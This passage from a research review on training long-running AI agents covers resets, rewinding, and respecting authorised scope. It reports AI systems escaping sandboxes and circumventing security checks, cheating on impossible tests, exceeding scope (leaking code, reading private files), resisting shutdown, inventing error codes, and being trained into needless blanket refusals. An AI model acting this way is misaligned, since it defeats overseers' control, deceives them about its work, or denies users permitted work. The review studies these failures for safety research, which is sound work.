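This kind of training needs an environment that can be restored after the agent makes mistakes. *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), also from Microsoft, describes copies of applications with a database that the designers control. The agent can change the data, and the designers can quickly restore it. They also inspect failed attempts to see whether the agent or the environment was at fault, so that the agent doesn't learn from defects in the copy.

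Such resets have a drawback, because an agent that always starts afresh never has to deal with problems it caused earlier. *CRONOS* (2026) studies a robot that has to keep going from one task to the next. The robot succeeded at 64 per cent of tasks when the researchers reset only the scenes it couldn't recover, such as those where an object had fallen off the table. Without those resets it succeeded at 14 per cent, because it spent much of its training in situations from which it could learn nothing. Forced resets also worked better than training the robot to put objects back itself. A useful compromise seems to be to reset only what the agent can't repair.

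*Connect the Dots* (2026) trains language models on long series of tasks in one environment. The agent carries notes about the environment from one task to the next, as in meta-learning. According to the paper, this works only if the notes are needed. If the agent can get full reward on each task from scratch, training on the series may teach it no more than training on separate tasks. For the software agent, the series might include a server that fails during the first repair and is still down during the third, so that remembering the failure saves time.

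Even a long series of obstacles in training can leave an agent poorly prepared if nothing changes while it is thinking. In real use, a package server may come back online, or a colleague may fix the problem, while the agent is still looking for another route. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in environments that keep changing without waiting for their next action.

### Returning to an earlier state

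Designers can let an agent undo its mistakes while it works, instead of training it to repair them. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files before every decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The program restores the files and context to that point and adds the note. This undoes the damage to the files and removes from the context the failed work that might lead to further errors.

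One test of rewinding, which returns an agent to an earlier point in its work, used 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements. After every submission, the agent was told the first requirement it had failed to meet, so it didn't have to detect all its errors unaided. GPT-5.4 completed 62 per cent of the assignments when it continued after each failure. For both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, rewinding worked better than continuing or starting over with notes from earlier attempts.

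An agent that doesn't realise it is stuck won't ask to go back. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, therefore add a second model that reviews the work at intervals. If it rates the urgency of another look at ρ, between 0 and 1, the next review comes after

L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

steps. With limits of 5 and 25 steps and an urgency of 0.8, that is 9 steps. When the reviewer decides to go back, the program looks for the latest saved point at which the cause of the failure is absent, so as to keep as much good work as possible.

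What the agent remembers also matters. Suppose it installs a compiler, then returns to a saved state from before the installation. A note that the compiler is installed would now mislead it, but a note that a library needs a compiler would still help. Yu and colleagues keep the second kind of note and treat the first only as a record of what happened earlier. Their method raised average success by up to 6.57 points over the alternatives without changing the model's weights, so there are no training failures to compare with the test failures. The test environments had to allow the program to save and restore them.

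Even mild run-time help can do harm. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) studies a program that refreshes an agent's outdated observations. Refreshing them helped the agent complete some tasks but caused it to fail others. Refreshing only when it was likely to help raised the success rate by 3 percentage points, or nine episodes out of 300.

The more serious limitation is that a program can restore only what it controls. AgentRewind restores files in the working directory, but it doesn't undo network requests or changes to outside services. If a package server is offline, rewinding only lets the agent try another approach from a clean working directory, and the server stays offline.

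Returning to an earlier state can make matters worse if the agent has already acted on the outside world. Suppose it asks a supplier to replace a licence, gets stuck and returns to a point before the request. The supplier still has the request, but the agent's restored context has no record of it, so the agent may well send a second one unless the note mentions the first. *ReflectPO* also depends on restoring earlier states, but only during training, where the designers control everything the agent can touch. After deployment, an agent that has sent the wrong request has to write to the supplier to correct it.

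## Which obstacles to overcome and which to respect

A crashed package server can stop the software agent from getting its reward, and so can one that the security team has switched off. The agent should work around the crash, but it should respect the shutdown even if it could easily get the library elsewhere. An agent's *scope* is the set of actions that those in charge have authorised for a task. An obstacle is *legitimate* if getting past it would take the agent outside its scope.

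The agent can't work out its scope from what the computer lets it do. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) separates authorisation from technical permission, which means only that the platform won't stop the action. For example, the agent may be able to use a password left in a configuration file even though nobody has authorised it to.

### What a completion reward favours

Suppose the package server is down and the agent has three options. It can try an authorised mirror, a second server that has the right version of the library 60 per cent of the time. It can use the password to fetch the library from a server it has no permission to use, which works 95 per cent of the time. Or it can honestly report that the repair has to wait. Training gives 1 point for a working program and, in some versions, takes away 4 points when a reviewer detects a violation. The expected rewards are:

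| | Completion reward only | Penalty, 5% of violations detected | Penalty, 50% of violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised mirror | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unauthorised server | 0.95 | 0.75 | −1.05 |
| Honest report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent is rewarded only for completing the task, the unauthorised server is its best choice and an honest report is its worst. The penalty makes the mirror a better choice than the server only if reviewers detect more than about 9 per cent of violations. If the mirror lacks the library, the agent must choose between the unauthorised server and an honest report, and the report is the better choice only if reviewers detect more than about 24 per cent. When the detection rate is between these figures, training favours an agent that tries the permitted mirror first but uses the unauthorised server if the mirror lacks the library.

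A penalty also discourages an action only if reviewers can detect it. If the agent knows of another unauthorised server that works equally often, and reviewers detect its use only 1 per cent of the time, using it is worth 0.91. Larger penalties can make up for rare detection, but they make false alarms do more harm. With a penalty of 70, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of authorised downloads would lower the value of using the mirror to −0.1, so the agent would do better to give up.

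### OpenAI's account of a persistent model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes staff's early use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they ran into restrictions, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

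In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then published the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

The earlier models may have been no more inclined to obey the restriction than the new one. They were less persistent, and that was enough to keep them inside the sandbox. An agent's record of obeying restrictions is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once training has made it better at overcoming obstacles.

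In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, it got around the check and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so it now monitors whole trajectories as well as single actions.

OpenAI paused use of the model and later restored limited access with new safeguards. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, so some violations probably happen because the agent has lost track of a limit rather than decided to ignore it. OpenAI doesn't say how large the improvement was, and forgetting can't explain the case in which the model announced that it was getting around a security check.

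### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents break the rules when they can't succeed within them. It uses programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, with tests that a language model altered to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, a test that required the answer 4 might instead require 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests might require both. The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

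GPT-5 cheated on tasks based on SWE-bench 76 per cent of the time in the one-off version and 54 per cent in the conflicting version. It cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time on the one-off version of a set of smaller, self-contained problems. Stronger models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Persistence increased cheating here too. When agents could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, their average success on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent, but cheating on the conflicting tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent.

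Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on the smaller problems than on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the smaller conflicting problems under a loose prompt and on 1 per cent under the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change in wording lowered its cheating rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

Letting agents end the task worked better. In the main experiments, an agent that stopped and explained the problem still got feedback about its failed submission and had to continue. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to have depended on the lack of an accepted way to stop.

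Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable an agent is. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
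|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure is useful for finding out how often the model will do a job as asked, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to succeed honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest informative tasks. There were already few of these, since only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

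### Overstepping when a permitted route exists

Agents also exceed their scope when they don't need to. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases of this and builds 286 tasks from them, all of which the agent could complete within its scope. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum, under the user's name.

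The researchers ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in 24 configurations. The agents exceeded their scope in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same, 19.1 per cent, in runs where they completed the task, so a completion score does not show whether an agent stayed within bounds. Letting the models reason for longer did not help.

In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to misbehave 23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.6 per cent for malicious instructions planted in the environment. Sometimes agents misbehaved just because they could not find what they needed. For example, when asked to find a sales target in its workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file, and it was still looking when it ran out of steps.

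Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their scope in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents violations, because an agent that asks may be more careful in other ways. The simulated user always replied and always refused requests to exceed the scope, which real users may not do.

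*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) presents a similar choice in 648 cases, each pairing a laborious permitted route with a tempting shortcut. One limit it tests is time, since an agent can also exceed its authority by continuing after it should have stopped. Shutdown, the obstacle in Soares's argument, is an extreme case of such a limit. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several models sometimes interfered with shutdown to finish a simple task, though critics reply that ambiguous instructions explain much of this.

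### Rewarding the agent for stopping

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for an honest report. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) does this for reasoning models by adding a "stop" action, available at any point, that earns a fixed reward. If an honest report earns 0.3, an agent that maximises its expected reward will continue only while its chance of success is above 30 per cent. It will use the mirror, which works 60 per cent of the time, but it will give up on a repair with a 20 per cent chance, even if the engineer would have wanted it to try. It will still choose the unauthorised server, at 0.95, unless reviewers catch enough violations.

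Even a small reward for stopping can teach an agent to stop almost every time. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), agents that searched for answers earned a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing. When trained by reinforcement learning from scratch, they came to refuse 99.9 per cent of the time, probably because an agent succeeds so rarely at the start of training that a small certain reward is worth more than trying. Once every attempt in a GRPO group is a refusal, the agent can't learn that trying would now earn more. Agents trained to imitate examples of refusal refused too rarely, only 10 to 13 per cent of the time.

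Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when GRPO favours an attempt over a sure payoff. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and then earns r, while the alternative always earns b, the basic condition is

pr > b

In one test, a small model could answer a school maths problem or say "I don't know". When it answered, it was right 70.1 per cent of the time. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and "I don't know" scores 0, then answering scores higher on average than declining as long as λ is below 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. With a larger penalty, a model that couldn't tell which of its answers were right would score highest by declining every problem, even though it could have solved about 70 per cent of them.

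Rewarding a response can also lead a model to give it more often when it is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether programs were correct, and rewarded them for finding an input that exposed a bug. When this reward was three times the break-even level, one model recognised only 45 per cent of correct programs as correct, and the other only 52 per cent. Similarly, an agent given a large reward for reporting deliberate shutdowns may start reporting ordinary outages as deliberate.

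Training can teach a model to be selective about when it stops. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) tested a model that had learned to decline tasks. When researchers forced it to answer anyway, it failed 86 per cent of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58 per cent of all tasks. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) instead recommends training the model to report its confidence and having the designers choose the threshold for stopping only when they deploy it. If the agent stops too often, they can then change the threshold without retraining it.

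All these methods teach an agent to stop when it would probably fail. At the package server, the agent has to stop because the route is unauthorised, even though it would probably work. An agent could therefore estimate its chances perfectly and still take the password.

### Impossible tasks and explicit limits

Designers can include training tasks that the agent should not complete. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model partly on unanswerable questions, where it must decline to guess and then identify the missing information or ask for it. Requiring an explanation makes it harder for the model to earn the reward by refusing everything. Designers could similarly train the software agent in simulated companies where the security team has closed the server, and give it the full reward for reporting this correctly.

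Such training needs a reliable way to score the decision to stop. According to *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), most existing methods use tasks where this is easy, because a premise is objectively missing or the answer can be checked. But whether an engineer would have approved a workaround is often a matter of judgement. The agent may also learn a shortcut. If every closed server in training has a notice containing the word "security", the agent may learn to stop when it sees that word instead of when a server is closed, which would be another case of goal misgeneralisation.

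Stating the scope explicitly helps when designers can foresee where the limit will matter. They can also enforce the limit with a program that checks each action. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, several agents competed on shared infrastructure, and such a program blocked violations and prevented most of the harm when the agents could win without breaking the rules. An agent could still harm a competitor without taking a forbidden action, by misreporting the state of its own task.

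Strict rules can also leave an agent with nothing acceptable to do. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) found that agents made up explanations, such as invented error codes, when no honest response satisfied all their rules. Zhong and colleagues' option to hand the task to a person avoids this because the agent always has an honest response available.

OpenAI also built evaluations from the incidents it had observed. These can test whether agents respect limits that nobody had thought to state, but only after an agent has crossed them. After a later incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds.

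### Needless refusals

An agent that always stops never exceeds its scope, so a test of restraint also has to measure whether the agent completes the tasks it should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and stop in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting evidence. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses.

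The 17 models passed an average of 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should complete and 59.1 per cent of the tasks where they should stop. If the two abilities were unrelated, models would pass both tasks in about 48 per cent of pairs (0.806 × 0.591). They passed both in 45.7 per cent, so being good at completing tasks doesn't seem to make models better at stopping when they should.

The two best models had almost the same overall score but did well on different kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5 per cent of pairs, scoring 90.5 per cent on tasks it should complete and 65.4 per cent on those where it should stop. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 per cent of pairs, scoring 76.5 per cent on the first kind of task and 79.0 per cent on the second. Which model is preferable depends on whether a needless refusal or a wrong action does more harm.

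Seven models also cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of failures came after a tool had shown the agent that reason, so more information alone would not have prevented most of them.

### Whether restraint carries over

Later training can undo restraint. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of a 20-billion-parameter model to have a particular character, then trained them with reinforcement learning in programming environments where they could cheat. Despite the character training, the models learned to cheat, and the cheating generalised to impossible tasks they hadn't trained on.

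OpenAI reports some evidence to the contrary. It says that improvement on its incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use, and that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access to the long-running model. Actual use is a more relevant test than another benchmark, but this evidence covers limited internal use of a constantly monitored model, and OpenAI gives no rates.

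In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claimed that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also reports fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, so the improvement apparently didn't come from refusing more often. But an agent that accepts a request may still stop at an obstacle, and the overview gives no comparable figure for how often Astra abandons permitted work.

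The newsletter Transformer doubts that the results carry over to real use, because Astra often recognises that it is being evaluated and may behave better as a result. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so fewer flags could partly reflect worse detection. METR had already warned in June that a model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. It took GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as a somewhat reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies.
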